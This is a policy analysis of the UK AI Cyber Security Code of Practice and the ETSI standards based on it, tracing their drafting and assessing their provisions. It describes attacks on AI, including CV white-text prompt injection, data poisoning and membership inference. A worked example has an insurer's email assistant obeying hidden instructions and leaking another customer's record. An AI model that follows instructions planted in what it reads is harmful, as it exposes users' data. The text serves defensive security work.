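# The UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and the ETSI standards based on it (TS 104 223 and EN 304 223)

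## From a 2024 consultation to a European Standard

The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI is a voluntary set of rules for protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems against attack. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) developed it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's technical authority on cyber security, and published it on 31 January 2025. It has thirteen principles, each with a few numbered provisions, which run from the decision to build a system to the disposal of its data. The Code does not cover attacks that criminals carry out using AI, or bias, ethics and AI safety, which other parts of government handle.

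The Code is voluntary, but DSIT wrote it in the language of standards bodies because it intended the text to become a standard. "Shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the Code, and "should" marks a recommendation. Within eleven months, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) had turned the Code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then into a full European Standard, EN 304 223. Both are free to download.

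### Four attacks

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names several attacks specific to AI, and readers need to understand four of them to follow the rest.

Data poisoning means planting malicious data in a training set to change how a model behaves. A spam filter that learns from users' reports is an easy target. An attacker can open a few hundred accounts and mark fraudulent messages containing a certain phrase as harmless, so that the filter lets through fraud with that phrase once it has retrained. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a finished system will read, so that the system follows them. This requires no access to the training data. For example, a job applicant might add white text to the white page of a CV, telling any AI screening tool to rank that CV first.

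Model inversion and membership inference are attacks on privacy. In model inversion, the attacker uses a model's outputs to infer sensitive facts about its training data, for instance by querying a face-recognition model repeatedly to reconstruct a likeness of someone in the training photographs. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Models tend to give more confident outputs for examples from their training data. Someone who has a neighbour's medical record can therefore feed it to a model trained only on HIV patients, and an unusually confident output reveals the neighbour's diagnosis.

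DSIT's glossary defines data poisoning and model inversion but not the other two. None of the provisions mention indirect prompt injection by name, although DSIT's introduction lists it as a reason for having the Code.

### The draft of May 2024

DSIT published a first draft of the code on 15 May 2024 in the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, a public consultation. The draft had twelve principles and built on guidelines that the NCSC had issued in November 2023. DSIT planned to finish a voluntary code and then take it to ETSI as the basis of a global standard. The consultation was due to close on 10 July but closed on 9 August, after a general election, and the new government kept the plan. DSIT had tentatively scheduled the hand-over to ETSI for September 2024, but in January 2025 it was still announcing this as a future step.

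Four commissioned studies were published to support the draft. Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University assessed the risks and found 22 attacks on AI systems, only a few of them real incidents and the rest demonstrations. Queen's University Belfast reviewed more than 415 publications. Peter Garraghan of the security firm Mindgard collected 45 distinct recommendations from 67 sources. IFF Research surveyed 350 UK businesses in January and February 2024 and found that 47% of organisations using AI had no AI-specific security practices or processes, a figure that the minister, Viscount Camrose, cited in the foreword.

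That figure is shakier than it looks. The annex to the consultation gives the same 47% as a share of all respondents, and the respondents included businesses that were only considering AI. The difference matters, since a firm that has not yet adopted an AI system has an obvious reason for having no practices to secure it. The survey covered seven sectors, and the UK government noted that its findings do not represent British business as a whole. Nor does "no AI-specific practices" mean no security: some of these firms presumably relied on their ordinary defences, and 14% of those without specific practices explained that they did not use AI for anything sensitive. (Another 14% had not thought about it or did not know enough.)

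Another result from the same survey may be more informative. When IFF asked businesses whether they expected particular security features in the AI products they bought, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. Few of these buyers were putting pressure on their suppliers, whatever the right base for the 47%.

### Who answered

DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), published on the same day as the Code, covers 123 responses. Organisations sent 68% of them. Of the individuals who responded, 44% were cyber security or IT professionals and 20% were academics. Many responses came from trade or membership bodies, mostly based in the UK and the US, that each represented multiple firms. Two came from other parts of the UK government.

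Only 72 organisations gave the location of their headquarters. Of these, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America and 11% in Asia. Only five (7%) were in Europe outside the UK, although European standards bodies would vote on the text a little over a year later.

Of the 116 respondents who answered the question on the two-part plan, 80% agreed with it, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. Support for including each of the twelve principles ranged from 83% for the principle on supply chains to 90% for the one on staff awareness, and no more than 9% opposed any principle. Between 101 and 108 respondents answered each of these questions.

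The 80% comes from a self-selected group, so it is not an estimate of opinion across British industry. People answer a government consultation on AI security because they have a stake in it, whether as vendors, as consultants who might sell help with compliance, or as trade bodies that respond to consultations as part of their work. Respondents also had to give a single yes or no to a voluntary code, a global standard, the choice of ETSI and the alignment of the two texts. Those who said no had different reasons, since some thought a new standard unnecessary and others wanted legal force immediately.

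Respondents who supported a principle agreed that it should be in the Code in some form, not necessarily as drafted. For most principles, one of the most common comments was a proposal for new provisions. DSIT also interpreted at least one result generously. When asked whether the draft had enough detail, 45% of 107 respondents said yes, 32% said no and the rest did not know, but DSIT described the 45% as "a majority".

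The consultation was still a fair test of whether industry found the draft intolerable, because anyone who did had twelve weeks to say so, and few did. The written comments, which had the most influence on the final text, are useful even if the sample was unrepresentative, because a sound objection to a provision is sound whoever raises it.

### From draft to final text

The largest addition was principle 13, on the end of a system's life, which covers handing over or decommissioning models and training data. Half of the 100 people who answered a question about gaps thought something was missing, but DSIT ruled most of what they wanted (ethics, bias, safety) out of scope. A minority asked for disposal to be covered, and DSIT agreed partly because the UK had endorsed, through the Council of Europe, an OECD definition of the AI lifecycle that can include end of life.

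DSIT made two changes to the roles in the Code. The draft used the term "data controllers", but respondents objected that it already has a fixed meaning in data protection law. DSIT replaced it with "Data Custodians", meaning whoever controls the permissions, policies and integrity of the data that an AI system uses. It also added "Affected Entities", for people and technologies that are affected by an AI system but are not its users. The definition covers those "not directly affected by AI systems", which must mean those indirectly affected, but read literally it includes nearly everyone. ETSI later copied the definition unchanged.

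Elsewhere DSIT loosened the text. It replaced a requirement to review security awareness material at least every six months with one to review it "regularly". The draft also recommended red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and evaluation by suitably skilled, preferably external testers. Respondents found this too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. The published Code does not mention red teaming, but it requires System Operators, the organisations that deploy AI in their infrastructure, to test a system before deployment, and recommends independent testers. DSIT also changed the provision on being able to restore a system to a known good state from a requirement ("shall") to a recommendation ("should").

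The treatment of public training data also changed, which matters for data poisoning. The draft required Developers (whoever creates or adapts a model or system) and data controllers to validate that data from public sources would not compromise their security. The final text keeps a general duty to check and sanitise data, but its provision on public sources requires Developers only to document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. DSIT explains in the provision that poisoned data is likely to be discovered after training, "if at all". That reasoning is realistic, but the provision now helps more with tracing an attack afterwards than with stopping one.

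Other provisions became stricter. The draft recommended that Developers include cryptographic hashes or signatures in their documentation. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. Under the Code, Developers "shall" release hashes for any model components they make available to others, so that recipients can check the components for tampering. Guidance for users on running and configuring a system also became a requirement, and the main duty passed from Developers to System Operators. The draft said System Operators "should" log all inputs and outputs, while the Code says they "shall" log system and user actions. DSIT calls this change slight in its response.

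The pattern, roughly, is that deadlines and named methods went out while duties to keep records and inform others grew firmer.

Some provision numbers in the government response do not match those in the published Code, which is the text to rely on. DSIT wrote that draft provision 3.5, on applying controls to the risks identified, had become provision 3.4 and had changed from a "should" to a "shall". It did become a "shall", but it is provision 3.1.3 in the published Code. Provision 3.4 of the Code covers continuous monitoring and uses "should". The response's numbers for the supply-chain principle do not match either, which suggests that DSIT wrote the response against a slightly earlier version of the Code.

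### From specification to standard

ETSI published its version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223), in April 2025, within three months of the Code. A technical specification is quicker to produce than a European Standard. The ETSI committee that drafts it, in this case the committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence, also approves it, and national standards bodies have no duty to act on it.

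A European Standard, or EN, has to pass a vote of those national bodies. Once it passes, they must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The vote on this text ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the text the day voting closed. The standard is titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) and is now numbered EN 304 223. National bodies had until 31 March 2026 to announce it and until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards.

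The EN is not law, and organisations in countries that have adopted it can still choose whether to follow it. Adoption also does not make it a harmonised standard, which is a European Standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Organisations that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the corresponding EU law.

The title and provisions stayed the same between April and December. Most of the visible changes came in the first step, when ETSI took over the Code. The second step mainly changed the status of the documents cited.

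| | The Code | TS 104 223 | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 31 January 2025 | April 2025 | December 2025 |
| Approved by | UK government | ETSI committee | National standards bodies |
| Links to roles in the EU AI Act | None | Developers can be "providers", System Operators "deployers" | As in the TS |
| Mapping to the AI lifecycle in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms | None | Yes | Yes |
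| UK data protection guidance | Yes | Replaced by a general note | As in the TS |
| Table of typical organisations and whether they fall in scope | Yes | Dropped | Dropped |
| Outside publications | Signposted at most principles | 21 listed as necessary for applying the text | All listed for information only |
| Document on assessing conformance | None | None | TS 104 216 |

In the specification, ETSI listed 21 outside publications as "necessary for the application" of the text, among them a quick guide from Google, a Cisco framework and a superseded draft from the US standards agency NIST. Read literally, this made conformance depend on documents, including company papers, that were never written as requirements. In the EN, ETSI moved all of them to the informative list, which is not needed for conformance. It also cited TS 104 216, which covers how to evaluate an AI system against the provisions.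 An assessor could therefore plausibly work from the EN, which was not quite true of the specification.

ETSI's editing left some inconsistencies in both versions. Both explain that the group "End-users" exists because "the voluntary Code" placed expectations on others to protect them, but neither introduces such a code. In both, one provision refers to the supply-chain clause for details on securing data, and another refers to the infrastructure clause for provisions on open source, but neither clause contains that material. Similar cross-references appeared in the May 2024 draft, and DSIT had removed them from the Code.

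### Who looks after the Code now

In DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that carries the Code, the government promised to update the Code and its implementation guide to match ETSI's versions. On 19 May 2026, more than five months after ETSI adopted the EN, the page showed no updates since the day it was published. In January 2026, DSIT's *AI cyber security* (2025), a page that gathers the related policy papers, still described the ETSI standard as future work. This does little practical harm because the provisions are nearly word for word the same. But a British reader who reads only the Code misses the notes on the EU AI Act and the pointer to the conformance document, and may not realise that a European Standard exists.

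In July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish DSIT, the ministry that made the promise, and split its work among three departments, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), a notice for a parliamentary hearing. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) assigns AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, and does not mention cyber security policy or the Code.

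The Code's most likely owner is the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The team that ran the 2024 consultation sat in DSIT's directorate for Cyber Security and Digital Identity, and DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), dated September, lists a unit with the same name. DCMS was also one of four bodies, including the NCSC, that issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) on 12 October. DCMS's ownership of the Code is inferred from where the directorate went, though it would be surprising if the Code had gone elsewhere.

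## What the thirteen principles require, and of whom

The provisions of the Code and EN 304 223 are so nearly identical that one account serves for both. The numbers used here are the Code's, which are shorter. (Provision 2.6 of the Code is 5.1.2-6 in the European Standard.)

### Five roles

DSIT sorts everyone with a stake in an AI system into five groups: Developers, who create or adapt it; System Operators, who deploy it; Data Custodians, who control its data; End-users, the employees and consumers who use it; and Affected Entities, who do not use it but are affected by it. System Operators include contractors who deploy a system for a client, and ETSI added those who maintain the system afterwards. One system can have several Data Custodians, since some data may come from the company deploying it and some from public databases.

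Nearly all the duties fall on Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians. End-users have one, in provision 5.4, which lists them among those who "shall" protect sensitive data such as training or test data. This is odd, because most End-users never see either. Affected Entities have no duties and appear only in provision 10.3, which recommends that Developers and System Operators support them during and after a security incident.

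A firm's role depends on what it does with a particular system, so one firm can hold several roles. In DSIT's examples, a software company that builds AI and runs it in-house is both a Developer and a System Operator. A company that only uses third-party components is a System Operator and has to follow only the relevant parts of the Code. A business that sells models but neither develops nor deploys them is probably outside the Code.

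The word "adapting" broadens these definitions the most. A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further on the company's own data, becomes a Developer. It then has to keep an audit trail of its models and datasets and set up separate environments for tuning. Many companies that do this would not call themselves AI developers. ETSI also notes that a System Operator that changes a system can become a "provider" under the EU AI Act.

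### From design to disposal

ETSI (2025) reported 72 provisions when it announced the technical specification, and a count of EN 304 223 gives the same total. Of these, 49 contain "shall" and 23 contain only "should". The 49 counted here as requirements include four (2.7, 3.1, 3.2 and 8.1) that also contain "should", so the count slightly overstates how strict the text is.

| Phase | Principle | With a "shall" | "Should" only |
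|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Designing for security | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluating threats, managing risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Documentation | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Testing and evaluation | 2 | 4 |
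| Deployment | 10. Communication with End-users and Affected Entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates and patches | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

In the design phase, organisations have to add AI security to their training programmes and tailor that training to each person's job (1.1 and 1.1.1). Before creating a system, a Developer or System Operator has to write down the problem it is meant to solve, the security risks and the plan for dealing with those risks (2.1).

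Provision 2.2 is the most ambitious in the text. Under it, Developers and System Operators "shall ensure" that a system can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and its own failure. Taken literally, this is more than anyone can promise, and DSIT concedes in provision 3.4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a firm applies. An assessor would presumably have to read 2.2 as requiring a serious effort. Provision 3.1.3 is looser still, because it requires System Operators to apply controls to the risks they find but lets them weigh the cost against their corporate risk tolerance.

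Provision 3.2 demands some candour. A Developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve has to tell System Operators, who have to tell End-users.

Principle 4 recommends that firms provide for human oversight (4.1) and design systems so that people can easily assess the outputs (4.2). Its only requirement on oversight applies to firms that count oversight as a control against some risk. They have to build and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work (4.3). A firm with no human oversight could therefore meet every "shall" under principle 4.

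In the development phase, firms have to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them (5.1), and publish a policy for people who want to report vulnerabilities (6.4). Developers have to confine any non-public training data to separate training and development environments (6.3), which could be expensive for a small company.

Every provision on the supply chain is a requirement. A System Operator that chooses a poorly documented or insecure component has to justify the choice in writing (7.2) and share that document with End-users (7.2.2), who may be staff or customers.

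The text is weaker on passing information down the supply chain. Developers have to document a system's design, but giving the documents to System Operators is only a recommendation (8.1). They also have to test whatever they release (9.1), but sharing the results is only recommended (9.3). Provision 10.2 partly makes up for this by requiring an outside Developer to supply the information that System Operators need for their guidance to users, which has to cover the system's limitations and the ways it might fail (10.2.1). System Operators also have to tell End-users how the system uses and stores their data, including any use for retraining (10.1).

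Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements, by five to three. Developers have to provide security patches "where possible" (11.1) and have contingency plans for when they can't (11.1.1). The two end-of-life provisions are both requirements. One is muddled, because a firm that transfers or shares ownership of a model has to "securely dispose of these assets" (13.1), even if it plans to keep using the model.

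Requirements tend to cover work that resembles ordinary IT security, such as inventories, access controls and suppliers. Recommendations tend to cover work whose methods are less settled, such as explaining a model's outputs or monitoring its internal states. Much of this pattern is probably due to the difficulty of requiring something that few organisations know how to do reliably. That does not explain why reading logs for signs of intrusion, an old and well-understood practice, is only a recommendation (12.2).

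### An email with hidden instructions

Suppose an insurer downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, and fine-tunes it on past correspondence. The insurer uses it as an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up policy records and sends replies. An attacker emails a routine question about a claim, with a hidden line telling the assistant to include another customer's record in its reply, and the assistant includes it.

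The insurer is a Developer because it adapted the model, a System Operator because it deployed the assistant, and a Data Custodian because it controls the policy records. The company that made the original model is a Developer too, but it may have no contract with the insurer and may never have heard of the Code. Claims staff who work with the assistant are End-users. The customer whose record leaked is probably an Affected Entity, and under the Code can hope only for the support that 10.3 recommends. (Data protection law applies separately.)

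Before building anything, the insurer has to assess the AI-specific security risks of the downloaded model (2.4), re-run evaluations on it (7.3) and, if the documentation is poor, justify the choice in writing (7.2). These provisions mainly help against a tampered or badly made model, and this attack doesn't depend on either. An evaluation that included hidden instructions could have shown how readily the model follows them, but 7.3 lets the insurer choose the evaluations.

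The insurer also has to analyse threats to its system (3.1). Covering AI-specific attacks is only a "should", and the three examples given (data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference) all concern training data. An insurer could work through that list without considering a hostile email. Provision 2.2 partly fills the gap because ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which includes such an email, but 2.2 sets a goal without giving a method for meeting it.

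Requirement 2.6 is the one most likely to have prevented the leak. Where an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, Developers and System Operators have to assess the risk of its permissions and grant only those it needs to function. If the assistant could open only the record of the verified customer whose email it was answering, it would have no other customer's record to reveal, even if the model followed the hidden instructions. Software outside the model would have to enforce this limit, because an attacker who can steer the model may also be able to make it ignore a rule in its prompt.

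However, 2.6 can also be read more loosely. Over a month the assistant needs almost every customer's record, so the insurer might give it standing access to the whole database and document that as necessary. Whoever carries out the risk assessment should catch the mistake, provided they know about this kind of attack.

The insurer has to test the system before deployment (9.2), but it could technically comply by sending the assistant a few hundred ordinary emails. Independent testers with relevant skills would very likely have tried a hostile one, but using them is a recommendation (9.2.1). Running new security tests after a major update is also a recommendation (11.2), which would matter if the insurer switched to a newer model after the assistant had passed its first tests. Keeping a log of changes to the assistant's standing instructions is another recommendation (8.3). The log would not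 have stopped the email, but it would help an investigator work out whether a recent change had made the attack possible.

The insurer must log system and user actions (12.1), but analysing the logs is optional (12.2). It could therefore comply in full and have a complete trace of the leak, yet first learn of it from a customer. If someone notices the leak, the incident and recovery plans that 6.5 requires would limit further damage. Staff could cut off the assistant's access to records and answer emails themselves while engineers fixed the fault.

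Provision 13.2 requires the insurer to involve its Data Custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details when it retires the assistant, so the provision would have made no difference to this attack.

An employee who approved each reply before it went out might also have caught the leak, but the insurer does not have to arrange this. Of the measures that would plausibly have helped, the requirements include tight permissions and a rehearsed incident plan but not outside testing, log analysis or human approval.

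### The implementation guide

Many of those who answered the Call for Views wanted more help with applying the text, so DSIT commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos. He also co-leads the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of common weaknesses in software built on large language models (LLMs). DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed each draft. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, already described the document as material for ETSI, which issued its own version in May 2025 as technical report TR 104 128. For each provision, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out the threat, some example measures and how they might work in four imaginary cases:

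- an organisation that builds a chatbot on another company's LLM
- a mid-size software company that trains an openly available model further to detect fraud
- a technology company that sells access to its own large model
- a small organisation that develops an LLM, for instance for legal work, and releases it openly

Provision 9.2.1, on independent testers, is a single sentence in the Code, and the guide gives examples of how to meet it. The chatbot's owner hires accredited penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, to cover the OWASP list. The fraud-detection company adds attacks from a second OWASP catalogue, which covers other kinds of machine learning. The company with its own large model also employs a reputable red team. DSIT removed red teaming from the Code, but the guide includes it as an example.

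The small organisation recruits red-teamers from the open-source community and pays outside experts only if it can afford them. Under provision 9.1, it also publishes a summary of its security findings alongside the model. Relying on volunteers is realistic for a small team with no security budget, such as one of five people, but it provides weaker assurance because volunteers choose what interests them and may not turn up.

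The guide makes similar allowances elsewhere. The small team describes its risk assessments on a wiki page, while a large company would adopt a formal risk management framework. Limits on how fast users can query a model do not apply to the small team's open release, because other people run the model on their own machines.

The entry on 2.6 is the most useful for the insurer. ETSI warns that attackers can coerce "agentic systems", AI systems that start and carry out actions on their own. It suggests listing every connection and permission the system has, then asking a security specialist what harm the system could do with them. The assessment should cover every state the model might be in, including those its designers did not intend. An insurer that followed this advice would be much less likely to give its assistant unrestricted access to the database. The guide also rates indirect prompt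 injection as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot and a low one for a tool that summarises internal documents. An assistant that reads emails from strangers is closer to the recruitment chatbot.

To protect privacy, ETSI advises the chatbot's owner against storing full prompts and responses unless they are anonymised or needed for troubleshooting. But an investigator with only timestamps and session numbers could not see what an attacker had written, though the insurer would still have the original email.

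Many entries in the guide only refer the reader to another case, and none of the four cases quite matches the insurer, which would have to combine the chatbot and fraud detector cases. Following an example also does not guarantee compliance. The examples are optional, and the guide does not cover how to verify that a firm meets a provision, so it is unclear whether an assessor would accept the wiki page.

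### What the text leaves out

ETSI defines an AI system as any engineered system that generates content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so the technical scope includes a small fraud-scoring model as well as an LLM.

The range of harms is much narrower, because the text covers attacks on AI systems but not attacks by them. Provision 3.1 requires firms to manage security risks "to their systems". A company could analyse every threat to its own systems and still miss the risk that its AI agent will break into someone else's network while carrying out a task.

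Some of the controls would also help with problems other than attacks. A limit on which records an assistant can open works just as well when the model makes a mistake as when a criminal is steering it, and the guide lists rate limits, logging and human oversight among the measures that can also reduce misuse. ETSI covers other harms in a separate technical report, *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026). When announcing the report, ETSI said it focuses on deepfakes, misinformation and disinformation, which still leaves out the agent in a stranger's network.

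Both versions also exclude from their scope "academics" who create and test systems only for research, adding in brackets that these systems will not be deployed. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers a company's experimental model, which may be well worth stealing even before release. Once employees start using the model in their daily work, the company is probably a System Operator and can no longer rely on the exclusion.

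The failure to name prompt injection in any provision is harder to defend, since DSIT and ETSI did name three attacks in 3.1, none of which involves instructions hidden in an email. The provisions do not name AI agents either. There is a case for general wording, because a standard that lists attacks goes out of date, and 2.2 and 2.6 do cover the insurer's problem for a reader who already understands it. But no provision deals with which instructions a system should trust, or requires a person's approval before the system takes a risky action. ETSI had defined both prompt injection and agentic systems in its guide by May 2025, but it left the provisions unchanged when it adopted EN 304 223 seven months later.

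## Whether AI needed a security standard of its own

Omitting prompt injection weakens the Code because these attacks are the best reason to give AI its own security standard. Even if an insurer patches its servers, encrypts its records and checks every login, an attacker can still manipulate its AI assistant with an email.

### The case for a separate text

In most software, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer can read them. A trained model gets its behaviour from data, so an attacker who poisons the data can change that behaviour without touching the code. In its 2024 consultation, the UK government cited this dependence on data as one reason to cover whole AI systems, not just models. It also relied on a risk assessment it had commissioned, which found broadly similar weaknesses across different kinds of AI. If so, one standard can serve both a chatbot and a fraud detector.

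The assessment is less helpful to the government where it links these weaknesses to poor design and development, an old problem that general software security standards already deal with.

The government was also concerned about buyers, because most of those surveyed expected no particular security features from AI suppliers or were unsure. It reasoned that a standard would give testing and certification firms something to check products against, so that buyers could verify what they bought and suppliers could compete on security. This is a good argument for a common standard, but a chapter on AI in an existing software standard might have been enough.

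The government also listed nine standards organisations with working groups on AI, and said that such work paid only limited attention to baseline security. It gave little evidence for this, since a footnote names six of the organisations but none of their drafts. However, ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, had no finished text on attacks against AI that DSIT could have adopted. Its document on the subject, ISO/IEC 27090, was still a draft in May 2026, when *prEN 18282* (2026) cited it. prEN 18282 is a draft standard on AI security from CEN and CENELEC, which write most European standards outside telecommunications.

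Garraghan's review had shown that there was plenty of security advice by 2024, but firms could choose which of it to follow, if any, and nobody had agreed which parts were the minimum. The lack of an agreed minimum is the most convincing part of DSIT's case, though it supports agreeing on one more than writing anything new.

### Why DSIT chose ETSI

DSIT said it took the Code to ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast.

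ETSI did move quickly, taking less than a year to turn the Code into a European Standard. CEN and CENELEC were due to send their own AI security draft out for comment by 27 August 2025 but did not do so until 7 May 2026. ETSI had an easier task, though, because it started from a finished text, while CEN and CENELEC had to write one to fit a law. ETSI's standard is also much cheaper. DIN (2026), the German standards body, charges at least €149.80 for a copy of the CEN-CENELEC draft, which is little for a bank but might put off a volunteer project.

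ETSI (2025) explains in a report on the EU AI Act that delegates to its committees represent their member organisations and that the committees normally work by consensus. Companies can therefore directly help write the rules they will later claim to follow. This tends to produce rules that firms find acceptable, which is good or bad depending on how demanding one thinks the rules should be.

Another reason for DSIT was probably the UK's existing position at ETSI, where British officials had led work on AI security documents, including one on the security of the data supply chain.

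The choice also had drawbacks. DSIT wanted a "global standard", but as ETSI acknowledges, the definition used in Europe counts only texts from ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as international standards. ETSI also says its specification followed a public consultation with "many EU and global stakeholders". This overstates European participation if it means DSIT's consultation, which had few known respondents from the rest of Europe. More importantly, the European Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the standards that support the AI Act.

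### The charge of duplication

A common objection from the minority of respondents who opposed the two-part plan was that a new standard was not needed. Others wanted DSIT to put its effort into other standards bodies, or into work by the US and the EU. The government had promised respondents confidentiality, and DSIT reported their objections as brief themes without names.

Only 32 people on either side explained their answer, so the numbers are small. But concern about scattered effort was more widespread than outright opposition. Of the 96 people who answered a later question, 54% said the government should engage with other initiatives or forums, and they often suggested other standards bodies. DSIT replied that it would keep taking part in such bodies and monitor work at ISO, CEN-CENELEC and the ITU to keep its approach aligned with theirs.

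The government's own documents contain some good evidence for the objectors' view. In the draft Code, footnotes to ten of the twelve principles referred software vendors to a separate code on software security for further requirements. DSIT also told respondents who worried about cost that the requirements came from "an extensive list of international frameworks and standards".

DSIT accepted part of the criticism. It cut back the provisions on infrastructure (6.1), to focus on AI, and on supply-chain processes (7.1), to match other frameworks. It clarified that AI security training belongs in a firm's existing training programme. It also removed a provision on data protection assessments after respondents objected to repeating data protection law in a security code.

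The mandatory ("shall") provisions overlap most with general security standards because they lean towards ordinary IT security. A firm with a good security programme could therefore meet many of them by extending what it already does. A general software standard would be unlikely to contain some of the others, such as documenting where training data came from or re-running evaluations on a downloaded model.

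### Three codes at once

The way DSIT organises its codes largely undermines one defence of the overlap, which is that a data scientist who has never read a software security standard can conveniently find everything in one document.

The AI Code is an addendum to the Software Security Code of Practice, which is for companies that develop and sell software. The UK government said it expected organisations covered by the AI Code to follow, at a minimum, both the software code and the Cyber Governance Code of Practice, which applies to any organisation that uses digital technology. It calls this approach modular because the codes range from general advice to guidance on particular technologies, and each firm picks those that fit its business. A company that resells models without building or deploying them is covered by the other two codes but not by the AI Code. The insurer with the email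 assistant would have all three to read, and possibly a fourth, for app developers, if it put the assistant in a phone app.

Some respondents understandably found this confusing. When DSIT published the AI Code in January 2025, the software and governance codes were still drafts, so the addendum came out before the document it supplements. To address the confusion, DSIT promised industry "a consistent message" about the various codes.

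One advantage of separate codes is that DSIT (or its successor) can revise the AI text without reopening the others, which matters because AI changes faster than most of what the others cover.

### From guidelines to requirements

A fairer test of the duplication charge is to compare the Code with the document it grew out of, the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The NCSC wrote the guidelines with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and published them in November 2023. They cover four phases: secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

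The UK government says 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, and this report uses that figure, though some accounts say 19 partners did. The government separately mentions 23 agencies and ministries that helped write them.

The Code draws heavily on the guidelines. At least seven of the draft's twelve principles had titles copied word for word from headings in the guidelines, such as "Secure your supply chain". The draft also reprinted a passage on what to consider when choosing a model, which DSIT later moved to the implementation guide.

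The main difference is that the guidelines are advice and contain no requirements that anyone could conform to or fail to meet. They are addressed to "you", which mostly means the provider of an AI system.

On supply chains, the guidelines advise readers to obtain well-secured and well-documented components from verified suppliers. The Code accepts that firms will sometimes use other components. When they do, Developers and System Operators have to assess the risk and put mitigating controls in place, and System Operators also have to give End-users a written justification. The Code also includes duties to re-run evaluations on released models and to tell End-users about model updates in advance. Both came from respondents and have no equivalent in the draft's supply-chain principle.

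The guidelines advise readers to log inputs such as prompts, within the limits of privacy law, so that they can investigate misuse. The Code requires System Operators to keep logs, but it is vaguer about what to record. DSIT replaced "inputs and outputs" with "system and user actions" because the original phrase had confused some respondents, but the new wording might not cover the full text of a prompt. A firm that followed the guidelines carefully could therefore have better evidence of an attack than one that did the minimum under the Code.

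The guidelines also stop at operation and maintenance, so they have no phase to match principle 13 on the end of a system's life.

For a firm that already followed the guidelines, the Code added paperwork and a few duties to its customers. The customers probably gain more, because they can write "shall" provisions into a contract much more easily than suggestions.

### The standard written for EU law

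EN 304 223 has notes that link its roles to those in the EU AI Act. These notes help readers who work with both texts, but they have no legal effect. The Estonian standards catalogue has a field for the directives or regulations connected with each standard, and for EN 304 223 the field reads "None".

EN 304 223 is almost certainly not a harmonised standard. As ETSI explained in May 2025, a standards body cannot simply decide to publish one, because it has to be responding to a request from the EU. ETSI had started no work under the Commission's AI Act request and was not preparing harmonised standards. The EU has begun to cite standards that came through the other route. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published a reference to EN 18286, a CEN-CENELEC standard on quality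 management for high-risk AI. (High-risk is the Act's category for AI in sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.)

ETSI compared its specification with the EU AI Act. It matched principle 1 to the Act's article on AI literacy, principle 3 to risk management and principle 4 to human oversight. It matched principle 2 to Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and described the principle as much more detailed than the Act. But it warned that a match between one of its documents and an article does not guarantee compliance with that article.

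The warning is justified, because Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, whereas principle 4 only recommends providing for oversight. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. ETSI's table matches none of the thirteen principles to that article, although the logging requirement in provision 12.1 looks like an obvious match. ETSI also identified unfinished work elsewhere in its programme. It described metrics for robustness and cybersecurity as a topic "gaining interest" and was still studying how people could reasonably oversee AI agents without being directly involved in their decisions.

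CEN and CENELEC are writing EN 18282 to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and the consultation in Germany ran until 15 July, according to DIN. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, so in late 2026 firms cannot yet rely on the standard to show that they comply with the Act. CEN and CENELEC may complete the last steps quickly, because an exceptional rule for AI standards lets them skip the final vote if the comment round goes well and leave the comments for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

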